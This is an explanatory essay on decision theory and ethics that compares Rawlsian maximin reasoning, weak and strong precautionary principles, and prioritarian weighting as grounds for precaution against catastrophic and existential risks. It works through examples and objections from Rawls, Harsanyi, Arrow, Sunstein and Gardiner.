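# Maximin reasoning about catastrophic risk, and prioritarian weighting as an alternative

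## What are maximin, precaution and prioritarian weighting?

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser cannot tell how things will turn out. It selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The name comes from *maximum minimorum*, the largest of the smallest values. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999) drew on the rule in *A Theory of Justice* to argue for two principles of social justice, though he thought it reasonable only under three special conditions. Other writers have since applied it to catastrophic risks such as climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. It is appealing there because nobody can say with much confidence how likely the disaster is, and maximin doesn't require a probability.

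In this debate, a catastrophe means mass death, the collapse of civilisation or the extinction of humanity. Smaller harms, such as a chemical spill or a bad recession, raise some of the same questions about caution, but a society can recover from them and learn from its mistake.

Prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is, might also support precaution. It is a view about how much benefits to different people are worth, whereas maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. People easily confuse the two because both give special attention to bad outcomes or badly off people.

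### Decision tables and expected utility

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a "state" (a way the world might be that the chooser does not control), and each cell is the outcome of that option in that state. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma uses the choice between living on a boat for a year and staying at home, where the two states are a seaworthy boat and an unseaworthy one. Each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how much the chooser values it. Thoma assigns 200 to a year on a seaworthy boat, 20 to a year on an unseaworthy one, and 100 to staying at home in either state.

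The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total. If the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, living aboard has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than the 100 for staying at home. Someone following maximin would stay at home, because 100 is better than the worst outcome aboard, 20, even if a surveyor put the chance that the boat is seaworthy at 99%.

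The same contrast appears when a society chooses whether to restrict a dangerous technology or proceed with it. In this example, everyone is alike, so one number gives each person's well-being. The numbers are invented, and equal steps on the scale stand for equal benefits, so a rise from 5 to 6 is worth as much to the person who gets it as a rise from 99 to 100.

| Option | Technology is benign | Catastrophe | Worst outcome |
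|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Proceed | 100 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin compares the last column and picks Restrict. The probability of catastrophe plays no part, so the answer is the same at one in two and at one in a million. Expected utility depends on it entirely. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, Restrict is worth 40 and Proceed is worth

100 × (1 − *p*) + 5 × *p* = 100 − 95*p*.

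The two are equal when *p* is 60/95, or about 63%. Below that figure expected utility favours Proceed, and above it Restrict.

Changing the values in the table shows how differently the rules behave. If the benign outcome of Proceed is worth 1,000 instead of 100, maximin still picks Restrict, while the break-even probability for expected utility rises to about 96%. If the benign outcome stays at 100 but the catastrophe is worth 39 instead of 5, maximin still picks Restrict, giving up a possible gain of 60 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the catastrophe is worth 41, maximin switches to Proceed.

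A table this small leaves out much, and Thoma discusses when that does harm. One answer in the literature is that a chooser may rely on a simplified table if there is good reason to think that a fuller one would lead to the same choice. The biggest simplification here is that Restrict removes the threat altogether, whereas real precautions often only make a disaster less likely. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) uses a simple model of such a precaution to compare a policy that limits carbon emissions with one that allows any level of them. The limits make drastic climate change less likely and leave people somewhat worse off if it never comes, but if it does come, people fare equally badly under both policies. Because the worst outcomes are the same, maximin ranks the policies equally, even if the limits cut the probability of drastic change from one in two to one in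 a thousand. Maximin supports a precaution only if it makes the worst case less bad.

### Risk, uncertainty and bounded uncertainty

Expected utility needs probabilities, and the case for maximin starts from situations that lack them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, builds on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty, which many writers call Knightian uncertainty. The chooser can list the possible outcomes in both cases, but can give each one a usable probability only under risk. Roulette is an example of risk. John Maynard Keynes, who drew a similar distinction, gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of uncertainty. Sunstein also borrows the social theorist Jon Elster's example that one could get a political scientist to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy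 in the year 3000, but hardly anyone would act on the number.

Writers use "uncertainty" in different senses. Thoma applies it to any case in which the chooser is not sure what will follow, and notes that some writers use it even when a person can judge the probabilities subjectively. Arguments for maximin need Sunstein's narrower sense, in which no usable probability is available. Ignorance is a further case, in which the chooser cannot even list the kinds of harm that might occur. A decision table is of little help there because nobody knows which columns to include.

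Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases between risk and full uncertainty, in which the chooser knows only that the probability lies within a range, such as 1% to 10%. A range of 1.99% to 2% is practically as useful as an exact probability, while a range of 1% to 99% provides almost no information. In the restrict-or-proceed example, a range of 1% to 10% is enough to choose Proceed, because its expected utility lies between 90.5 and about 99, well above the 40 for Restrict. A range of 50% to 80% is not enough to determine the better option, because the expected utility of Proceed could then be anywhere from 24 to 52.5. Expected utility can therefore guide a choice without an exact probability, as long as the better option is the same across the whole range.

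Someone with no bounds on the probabilities might treat every state as equally likely, a proposal known as the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein rejects it as arbitrary, since nothing in such a case supports equal probabilities over any others. In the example, the result depends on how the analyst divides the states, even though the technology stays the same. With two states at 50% each, Proceed is worth 52.5 and wins. If the analyst splits the catastrophe into an accident and deliberate misuse, each leaving people at 5, the three equally likely states make Proceed worth about 36.7, and Restrict wins.

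### Weak and strong precautionary principles

The precautionary principle, used in law and diplomacy, is a family of rules that call for or permit protective measures against serious harm before science has established that the harm will occur. Buchak distinguishes a weak form, in which a lack of certainty is no reason to hold back from protective measures, from a strong form, in which the possibility of serious harm is itself a reason to take them.

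Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a standard statement of the weak kind of precaution. It covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and bars states from using a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". It doesn't settle whether they should act. It is also compatible with expected utility, which weights outcomes by their probabilities and so doesn't require certainty. The word "cost-effective" means that the cost of the measures still matters.

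The strong form appears in the Wingspread Conference's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Thirty-two scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists wrote it at a meeting in Racine, Wisconsin, so it has no legal force. They wrote that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established how the harm would occur, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, reports in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) that participants objected to risk assessment and cost–benefit analysis on the grounds that they give new products the benefit of the doubt.

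In the restrict-or-proceed example, the weak form implies that the society should not dismiss Restrict merely because the catastrophe is unproven. Under the strong form, the possible fall to 5 counts in favour of Restrict, but the principle does not specify how heavily it should count against the 60 units that each person forgoes if the technology turns out to be benign. Buchak lists three complaints that critics make about the strong form: it lacks an adequate justification, it is vague (as in this example), and it focuses on one kind of worst case although every policy, including precaution, carries some risk of harm.

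Maximin appears to answer the first two complaints. It is exact, and it gives a reason for precaution that does not require a probability. Sunstein remarks that it might lead regulators to what he calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, with elaborate measures against potentially horrific risks. It does not answer the third complaint, because a chooser who looks only at worst outcomes ignores the downsides of precaution in all the others.

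### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism starts from a different problem, how to distribute benefits between people. In *Equality or Priority?*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) named the view and gave it its first influential statement, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. His opening example, to which he gives rough numbers, comes from Thomas Nagel. A parent of two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap, can move to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish or to a city where the other could get special treatment.

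| Move | Healthy child | Handicapped child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the city | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| To the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian counts every unit of well-being equally and so chooses the suburb, which has the higher total. A prioritarian gives the one unit at stake for the worse-off child more weight than any one of the five at stake for the other, but chooses the city only if that one unit outweighs the five together. Prioritarianism alone does not determine how much extra weight the worse off should get, and Parfit left that to judgement.

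Utilitarians and prioritarians disagree about a transfer of three units of well-being from someone at 10 to someone at 2, which leaves them at 7 and 5. A utilitarian is indifferent because the total is unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains that every prioritarian must count the transfer as an improvement, however little extra weight they give to the worse off.

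Prioritarianism gives priority to people because their absolute level of well-being is low, not because they are worse off than others. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. This matters for catastrophic risk because a disaster may leave everyone equally badly off. Someone who objected only to inequality would find nothing wrong with a world in which every person is at 5, whereas a prioritarian would think it especially important to make those people better off.

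Rawls's difference principle also favours those at the bottom, but much more strongly. It requires a society to arrange social and economic inequalities so that they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Parfit reads it as an extreme form of the priority view that gives the worst-off group absolute priority, so no gain to anyone else, however large, can make up for a loss to that group. Rawls considered the objection that whether the better placed may receive a billion dollars would then depend on whether the worst placed gain or lose a penny. He replied that such choices do not arise under just institutions. Ordinary prioritarianism avoids the objection because it allows a large enough benefit to the better off to outweigh a small one to the worse off.

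The difference principle is narrower, too. It applies to a society's basic institutions, alongside guarantees of equal liberty and fair opportunity, and the least advantaged are roughly the lowest income class. It does not address how a regulator should respond to a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster. Rawls avoided calling it "maximin" and kept that word for the rule of choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* adds that he later denied that the maximin rule alone could justify the difference principle.

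Prioritarian weighting does affect the choice between Restrict and Proceed. If the society proceeds and the catastrophe comes, each person ends up 35 units lower than under Restrict, at the bottom of the scale, where changes in well-being matter most. If the technology is benign, each person gains 60 units, but higher up the scale, where gains matter less. The probability of catastrophe at which Restrict becomes the better choice is therefore below 63%, and it falls as the priority gets stronger. Unlike maximin, this reasoning requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. It also assumes that everyone has a level of well-being in every outcome, which is a problem when the catastrophe is extinction and many people would never exist.

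Another proposed replacement for maximin, from Buchak, gives extra weight to worse scenarios instead of worse-off people. Either proposal would matter most where maximin does not apply, and Rawls said that maximin is not, in general, a suitable guide to choice under uncertainty. Precaution would need a different justification if the conditions for maximin fail, as they may when a catastrophic risk has usable bounds on its probability, or when people badly want the benefits that their society forgoes by restricting a technology.

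## When did Rawls think maximin was reasonable?

Rawls wanted maximin only for choosing the principles that govern a whole society. He set out his conditions for using this "unusual rule" in section 26 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Within a few years, several economists had attacked this part of the book.

### Rawls's table and the three conditions

Rawls begins with a person who must choose among three decisions without knowing which of three circumstances will hold. The entries in his table are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

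| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Maximin picks the third decision because the person gains $500 at worst, whereas the other decisions could cost $700 or $800. The 1999 edition prints that worst outcome as −5 instead of 5 (in hundreds of dollars), which conflicts with Rawls's remark that the person gains five hundred dollars at worst, but the choice is the same either way.

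Maximizing expected gain may lead to the same decision as maximin here. If the three circumstances are equally likely, the third decision has an expected gain of about $633, against $433 for each of the others. The two methods lead to different decisions once Circumstance 1 is unlikely enough. If its probability is 1% and the other two circumstances are equally likely, the second decision has an expected gain of about $1,030 and the third only about $700, but the third is still the maximin choice.

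Rawls accepts that computing the expected gain is the natural way to choose, so anyone who follows maximin instead needs a reason to set the probabilities aside. He lists three features of a situation that make maximin plausible, borrowing them from the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965):

1. Knowledge of the probabilities is "impossible, or at best extremely insecure" (the probability condition).
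2. The chooser cares "very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees (the gains condition).
3. The rejected options have outcomes "that one can hardly accept" (the unacceptable-outcomes condition).

According to Rawls, these features work best in combination, and the model case for maximin has all three to the highest degree. He didn't think the rule was self-evident, and in a passage from the first edition that Sunstein quotes, he called it "a maxim, a rule of thumb". Sunstein compares Rawls's cases to a "negative freeroll", a bet in which one can lose but can't win anything worth having.

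The restrict-or-proceed example does not fit that description because it fails the gains condition. Rawls's entries are sums of money, and a person might care little about an extra few hundred dollars. The numbers for Restrict and Proceed measure well-being, so a rise from 40 to 100 is a large benefit by definition. To meet the condition, the benign outcome of Proceed would have to be barely better than 40. As it gets closer to 40, the exact probability of catastrophe matters less, because expected utility favours Restrict even at low probabilities. Expected utility favours Restrict when the chance of catastrophe is above about 5.4% if the benign outcome is 42, and above about 0.3% if it is 40.1.

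Rawls gives a series of tables in which maximin goes wrong. One option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always picks the second option, since 1/*n* is more than 0. When *n* is 1,000, that means giving up a chance of 1,000 to be sure of a thousandth. Rawls agrees that at some point this becomes irrational. He answers, as he did to the objection about the billion dollars and the penny, that such choices do not arise when people are choosing the basic institutions of a society. A regulator who wants to use maximin outside Rawls's theory can't rely on that answer and has to show that the choice at hand is not of this kind.

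### How the original position meets the conditions

Rawls had in mind a choice made in the "original position", a thought experiment in which people agree on principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology, economics and politics, but not their own class, talents, religion, aims or generation, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. They choose mainly between Rawls's two principles and the principle of average utility. Rawls's principles require equal basic liberties for all, and then fair equality of opportunity together with the difference principle. The principle of average utility requires a society to make average well-being as high as possible.

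In the first edition Rawls wrote that he had defined the original position so that maximin would apply to it. He hoped to build a conclusive argument for his principles by describing a situation in which it is rational to be as cautious as the rule requires. He points out that a person would choose the two principles for a society in which an enemy was going to assign them their place. The parties, as Rawls calls the people in the original position, don't believe they have such an enemy, because they should not reason from false premises. But he thinks their situation calls for the same caution.

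The veil of ignorance satisfies the probability condition. The parties have no basis for judging what sort of society they will live in or what position they will have in it. They can't even list the possible societies, so they have less information than a decision table contains, and Rawls claims only "a relation" between his argument and the maximin rule. They also have to justify their choice to their descendants, who will live with the results, and Rawls thinks people are more reluctant to take great risks for their descendants than for themselves.

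Rawls bases his case for the gains condition on his two principles. If they secure everyone's basic liberties and a decent standard of living, the parties may see little reason to try for more. He considers this argument "practically decisive" if liberty has priority, meaning that people would not trade a basic liberty for any economic gain. The condition is harder to meet if the guaranteed minimum is low or undefined. Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, reports that critics find Rawls's account of this minimum imprecise.

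The unacceptable-outcomes condition depends on what the rival principles might permit. Rawls mentions the claim that maximising utility could sometimes justify slavery or serfdom, or at least serious violations of liberty, for the sake of larger benefits to others. He does not try to show that it would. His argument requires only that the parties cannot rule out this possibility and could choose other principles that exclude it.

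### Harsanyi's job in Chicago

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) asks the reader to imagine living in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so taking it means flying there.

| Choice | The plane has an accident | The plane has no accident |
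|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

Maximin requires taking the New York job, however safe the flight and however much better the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that a consistent follower of the rule could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He thinks the underlying fault is a failure of continuity, because the rule makes behaviour depend entirely on an event, however unlikely it is.

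The example is a good argument against maximin as a general rule, but Rawls had already said that maximin was not a general rule. Two of his conditions for using it fail here. Airlines have accident records, so the traveller can reasonably estimate the danger, and the traveller cares a great deal about the difference between the jobs.

Harsanyi also objects to Rawls's restricted use of the rule. He grants that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when the chosen option has the highest expected utility or close to it. Where the two rules differ substantially, he thinks maximizing expected utility is always better. The version of the restrict-or-proceed example in which the benign outcome is worth 40.1 supports him, because there the rules favor different options only when the probability of catastrophe is below 0.3%, and even then their expected utilities differ little. However,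 Harsanyi's comparison needs probabilities, so a chooser who has none cannot use expected utility to check the choice maximin recommends.

Harsanyi then considers what maximin would lead the parties to accept. In his example, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. On Harsanyi's reading, the difference principle requires the doctor to give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do the healthy patient much more good. Rawls could answer that his principle applies to a society's basic institutions, not to a doctor's decisions, but Harsanyi thinks that counterexamples still matter when they concern a theory's most fundamental principles. A prioritarian, by contrast, could give the drug to the healthy patient.

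### Does maximin assume infinite risk aversion?

A risk-averse person prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same expected value, and a very risk-averse person will give up a lot of expected value to avoid the gamble. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) called concern with only the worst outcome an extreme form of risk aversion. He showed that average utilitarianism approaches maximin as people's risk aversion grows without limit.

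Arrow starts with people who have an equal chance of being any member of society, and lets a number *a* measure how averse they are to risk. The value of a policy is then

*W* = (Σ *U*ᵢ^(−*a*))^(−1/*a*),

where *U*ᵢ is the level of the person in position *i*. Raising a small number to a negative power gives a large one, so the worst-off positions dominate the sum, and they do so more strongly as *a* rises. As *a* approaches infinity, *W* approaches the level of the worst-off person.

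The same formula applies to the restrict-or-proceed example if each term is multiplied by its probability. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, proceeding is as good as having 84 for certain with *a* = 1, and about 45 with *a* = 2. Both are above the 40 for Restrict. With *a* = 3 the figure falls to about 23, so Restrict is better. But even someone with *a* = 3 would proceed if the chance of catastrophe were below about 0.18%. For any finite *a*, proceeding is better when that chance is low enough, so only an infinite *a* gives the maximin answer at every probability above zero.

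The economist Richard Musgrave, whom Sunstein quotes, thought infinite risk aversion "unlikely". Even with a great deal at stake, people might reject maximin and accept a slightly lower guaranteed minimum for a chance at larger gains.

Replying to his economic critics in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls wrote that the maximin standard for distributing goods and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". He gave reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. Those separate reasons protect the difference principle from some of the attacks on the decision rule, but they do not support the case for precaution against catastrophe, which relies on that rule.

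His other reply, in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (1974), addresses the charge directly by treating risk aversion "as a consequence, not as an assumption". *A Theory of Justice* suggests what he meant. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties don't know whether they like taking chances, so the argument can't rest on their being unusually timid. Rawls instead tries to show that his principles are the rational choice for anyone with a normal aversion to uncertainty about their most basic interests. The parties are cautious because they could lose their freedom, have no idea of the odds and can secure something satisfactory instead. An ordinary person who accepts the risk of flying to Chicago might be just as cautious in that situation.

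Fried (2020) argues in *Facing Up to Scarcity* that this leaves no disagreement of principle with the utilitarians. If people in the original position were infinitely risk averse, their utility functions would reflect it, and maximising expected utility would lead to maximin. On this view, the dispute is empirical and concerns what people prefer. Arrow's formula also links maximin to expected utility through infinite risk aversion. Rawls concedes part of the point in the revised edition, where he says that a reasonable degree of risk aversion could bring average utilitarianism very close to the difference principle.

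Sunstein rejects the charge of infinite risk aversion for a different reason. Measuring someone's risk aversion means asking what odds they would accept, and under Knightian uncertainty there are no odds. He illustrates the charge with a choice between two options. The first offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, while the second is certain to turn out badly. Choosing the second, as maximin requires, would be senseless, but the example works only because it states the probabilities. Sunstein accepts that the charge has some force under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that the probability of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule could still require them to eliminate the risk at any cost. This defence therefore becomes weaker as estimates of a catastrophic risk improve.

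In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls later gave the condition about missing probabilities a relatively minor role and rested the argument mainly on the other two. If those two hold in full, someone gains nothing of value by gambling and could lose something essential, so the odds don't matter to them. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* objects that the case for maximin then depends entirely on assuming that worse outcomes are unacceptable and that better ones don't matter to the chooser. For catastrophic risk, the change means that a rough estimate of probability does not by itself rule out maximin, and that a case for maximin has to show that people would lose little of value by taking the precaution.

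### Do people always have probabilities?

Sunstein's reply to the charge assumes that some choices lack probabilities, which many economists deny. They follow Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, who treated probability as a person's degree of belief and showed how to recover it from choices. Suppose someone can choose between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if a red ball is drawn from an urn. If they are indifferent when 30 of the urn's 100 balls are red, they treat rain as having a probability of 30%. The same method works for events with no track record, at least if the person's choices are consistent in the ways Savage's axioms require. Milton Friedman took Savage's view and rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty because we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

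Knight thought that uncertainty was real and that modelling subjective probabilities could not remove it. Keynes agreed that about some matters "we simply do not know". In 1937 he wrote that people cope by assuming that the future will resemble the present, trusting that current prices already reflect what is coming, and copying everyone else. He thought all these habits were liable to collapse. Elster, as his Norwegian example suggests, denies that people should act on a probability merely because they can name one.

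Sunstein sides with Knight, Keynes and Elster. His two Labradors' reactions to cars, strangers and strange noises also reveal subjective probabilities, but he doesn't think this shows that the dogs never face uncertainty. He then imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. Agreeing to draw may reveal a belief that blue is at least as likely as green, but it provides no information about what is in the urn.

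The two sides are partly answering different questions. Friedman's claim mainly describes behaviour, so Elster could accept it and still deny that such numbers are a good basis for policy. Savage's theory is more of a challenge, because its axioms are meant to describe how a rational person would choose, and someone who refuses to act on any probabilities will violate some of them. But different axioms lead to different results. Arrow, who called the dispute "unresolved", had worked with Leonid Hurwicz on axioms for choice under ignorance that make an option's ranking depend only on its best and worst outcomes, whereas maximin uses only the worst. Sunstein concludes from this kind of work that nobody has ruled out maximin as a rational response to uncertainty.

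Rawls's probability condition holds if estimates are "extremely insecure", so it can hold even when people have subjective probabilities. An expert may be willing to bet at certain odds while having very little evidence for them. Rawls thinks a probability can justify a decision of this importance only if it has some basis in known facts. For a catastrophic risk, the condition therefore depends on how good the evidence is, not on whether someone can produce a number. Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually at least put bounds on a probability.

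### The principle of insufficient reason

Harsanyi had used a version of the original position in the 1950s, before Rawls, to argue for utilitarianism. In his version each person assumes an equal chance of being anyone in the society. If there are *n* people with levels of well-being *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the expected well-being of someone who might be any of them is

(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ,

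which is the society's average. A person who maximises expected utility therefore chooses the society with the highest average, and the original position leads to average utilitarianism instead of the difference principle. Rawls objects that nothing in the situation supports the equal chances. The parties could get them only from the principle of insufficient reason.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied the principle to a choice between two urns with different proportions of black and red balls. Someone who doesn't know which urn is in front of them should start by giving each a probability of 50%. Suppose 90% of the balls in the first urn are black, and 30% in the second. The chance of drawing a black ball is then 60%, and drawing one raises the probability that it is the first urn from 50% to 75%. Supporters of the principle like that it handles ignorance and evidence in a single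 system. The starting point may be arbitrary, but it rules out neither urn, and further draws will correct it.

The parties in the original position choose only once and cannot gather evidence to revise their starting probabilities. A society facing an unprecedented catastrophe is in a similar position if the first clear evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Rawls agrees that it is generally better to use hunches systematically than haphazardly, but he insists that the parties would discount probabilities based only on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats outcomes as equally likely when there is no evidence to favor any of them, because their descendants would have to live with the result. Sunstein's objection that the equal probabilities are arbitrary also applies here, as does the problem that the answer changes when an analyst divides one catastrophe into two.

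Harsanyi has a better defence of equal chances than Laplace's. The equal chances in his model can represent impartiality rather than a guess about the facts, since giving oneself the same chance of being each person counts everyone's interests equally. Fairness clearly requires that people not know who they will be, but it is less clear why they should also be unable to reason as though they were equally likely to be anyone. The probability condition holds in the original position only because Rawls rules out this reasoning. Harsanyi's defence doesn't help with real catastrophes, however, because impartiality between people is no reason to think that a new technology is as likely to be disastrous as benign.

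### Existential risk behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls never discussed existential risk, but Porter and Gibbons ask in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* how the parties in his original position would view it. They define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's ability to exercise two capacities central to Rawls's theory: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Extinction would do this, and so would a worldwide tyranny from which people could never recover.

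The parties do not know which generation they belong to, and Rawls says they must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that left it exposed to extinction. People would also have reason to fear for themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and Porter and Gibbons argue that a generation facing anything within a factor of ten of that would be greatly concerned for itself. Rawls also recognised a principle that comes before his other two, requiring a society to meet people's basic needs so that they can use their liberties. An existential catastrophe would make it impossible to meet those needs.

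Porter and Gibbons use this to challenge one of the basic liberties, the equal right to vote and to seek office. They argue that democracies suffer from ignorant and irrational voters and a bias towards short-term benefits, so it is doubtful that democracy always minimises existential risk, and nobody knows which system would. The parties therefore have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, and to allow experiments with some liberal but non-democratic systems, such as giving more political influence to informed voters or choosing legislators by lottery. These systems would still have to respect all the other requirements of Rawls's principles, such as liberty of conscience and fair equality of opportunity.

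Porter and Gibbons say that the reason is significant but might not be decisive, and they do not weigh it against Rawls's argument that political equality supports people's self-respect. They consider the reply that a democratic constitution could address the problem with devices such as judicial review, but answer that existing democracies have tried many such devices and still do very little about existential risk.

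A cautious party might still have reason to keep the equal vote. Porter and Gibbons count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, and people without equal political power may find it harder to stop a government from taking away their other liberties. Porter and Gibbons show that democracy might not be the safest system, but they don't show that a safer one exists.

Existential risk is also a problem for Rawls's own use of maximin. He argued that his principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, but no constitution can rule out an asteroid or an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. If extinction is possible under every set of principles, they all have the same worst outcome, and maximin ranks them equally, as it did the two emissions policies in Buchak's model. To prefer institutions that make extinction less likely, the parties would have to compare probabilities, at least roughly.

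## How did Rawls's conditions become a precautionary principle, and is it consistent?

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner extended Rawls's conditions from the theory of justice to environmental policy. He used them to determine when a society should act on the worst case. He wanted to defend precaution against critics who thought it either empty or extreme.

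Critics call weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, empty. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see Principle 15 as more than a truism, because no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before recommending cost-effective measures. Critics call the strong version extreme. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, reports a related worry that people could use the principle to stop any activity, however beneficial, because of any fear, however fanciful.

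### Gardiner's example and the filter

Gardiner begins with a choice between two options, which Sunstein quotes from the 2006 paper.

| Option | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | The chooser receives $100 | Someone shoots the chooser |
| B | The chooser receives $50 | The chooser gets a slap on the wrist |

Maximin picks B, because B's worst outcome is a slap on the wrist and A's is a bullet. Sunstein points out that A might be the better choice if it were 99.99999% certain to pay $100 and B were just as certain to end in the slap, so the example supports maximin only if the chooser doesn't know the odds. The example also depends on the sum being small. Few people would risk their life for $100, but if A offered enough money to pay for a child's life-saving operation, a parent might reasonably choose it, even without knowing the odds.

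Gardiner derives from such cases what he calls the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle: when all three of Rawls's conditions hold, a society should take precautions to avoid the worst case. He thinks running the risk is the extreme choice under those conditions, which reverses the charge of extremism.

Rawls's conditions thus narrow the range of cases to which the strong form applies. A highly beneficial activity fails the gains condition, and an activity with well-measured dangers fails the probability condition. The principle doesn't call for precaution in either case, although there may be other reasons for caution. The conditions exclude the original restrict-or-proceed example, which fails the gains condition, but could admit the version in which the benign outcome is worth only 40.1. Gardiner thinks many people who appear to reject precaution in principle really disagree about whether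 the conditions hold in a particular case.

Gardiner's examples in 2006 were climate change and genetically modified crops, and Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein thinks the crops and nuclear power now look like badly outdated examples, but he doesn't count this against the general idea. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong.

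### Does a "realistic" threat need a probability?

Rawls's conditions would still cover some absurd worries. For example, a rude remark at a state dinner could start a quarrel that ends in nuclear war. Nobody has a reliable probability for this, the outcome is unacceptable, and people could live well without state dinners. Gardiner therefore adds that the outcomes must be "realistic", so that only credible threats count. Hopster writes that everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this requirement.

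The requirement appears to conflict with the probability condition. Calling the state-dinner war unrealistic means judging it very unlikely, and Sunstein says that people who can do this can assign at least some probabilities. He supposes Gardiner means that we sometimes know a bad outcome has only a trivial chance of occurring.

Requiring a mechanism does not remove the need to consider likelihoods, because a threat can have a mechanism and still be unrealistic. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version of the principle that restricts an activity if a "scientifically plausible mechanism" could lead from it to a catastrophe. Historians can explain how insults lead to quarrels and quarrels lead to wars, but the state-dinner scenario is still silly because the whole sequence is so unlikely.

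However, people can judge likelihood without assigning a number. In one of Stefánsson's examples, a decision-maker has evidence that solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, would make a climate catastrophe less likely, but cannot say by how much. People might similarly call a threat realistic because they think it more likely than some benchmark, such as an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If that is all they know about the catastrophe in the restrict-or-proceed example, Proceed could be worth anything from 5 to almost 100, and expected utility cannot guide the choice. The realism requirement therefore does depend on probability, but only on a lower bound. Rawls's probability condition can still hold, because an estimate with no upper bound is extremely insecure.

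The lower bound creates its own problem, because a threat slightly above the benchmark receives the full caution of maximin, while an almost equally likely threat below it receives none. This is a milder form of the discontinuity that Harsanyi found in maximin.

### Triviality and the cost of many precautions

Sunstein objects that the principle risks being trivial. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe at almost no cost, it obviously should, just as anyone might as well pay $1 to remove such a danger. Real disputes are about precautions that impose heavy burdens. Removing the worst case for every pandemic risk, for example, might require people to stay at home "today, tomorrow and the day after". Strict regulation of genetically modified food could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

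Gardiner replies that the gains condition concerns how much a loss matters, not its dollar value. He imagines that people could prevent catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two years longer for more luxury goods. The goods might be worth a huge sum, but losing them would be relatively unimportant. He concludes that the real task is to work out which gains people should care little about, a substantial question in ethics.

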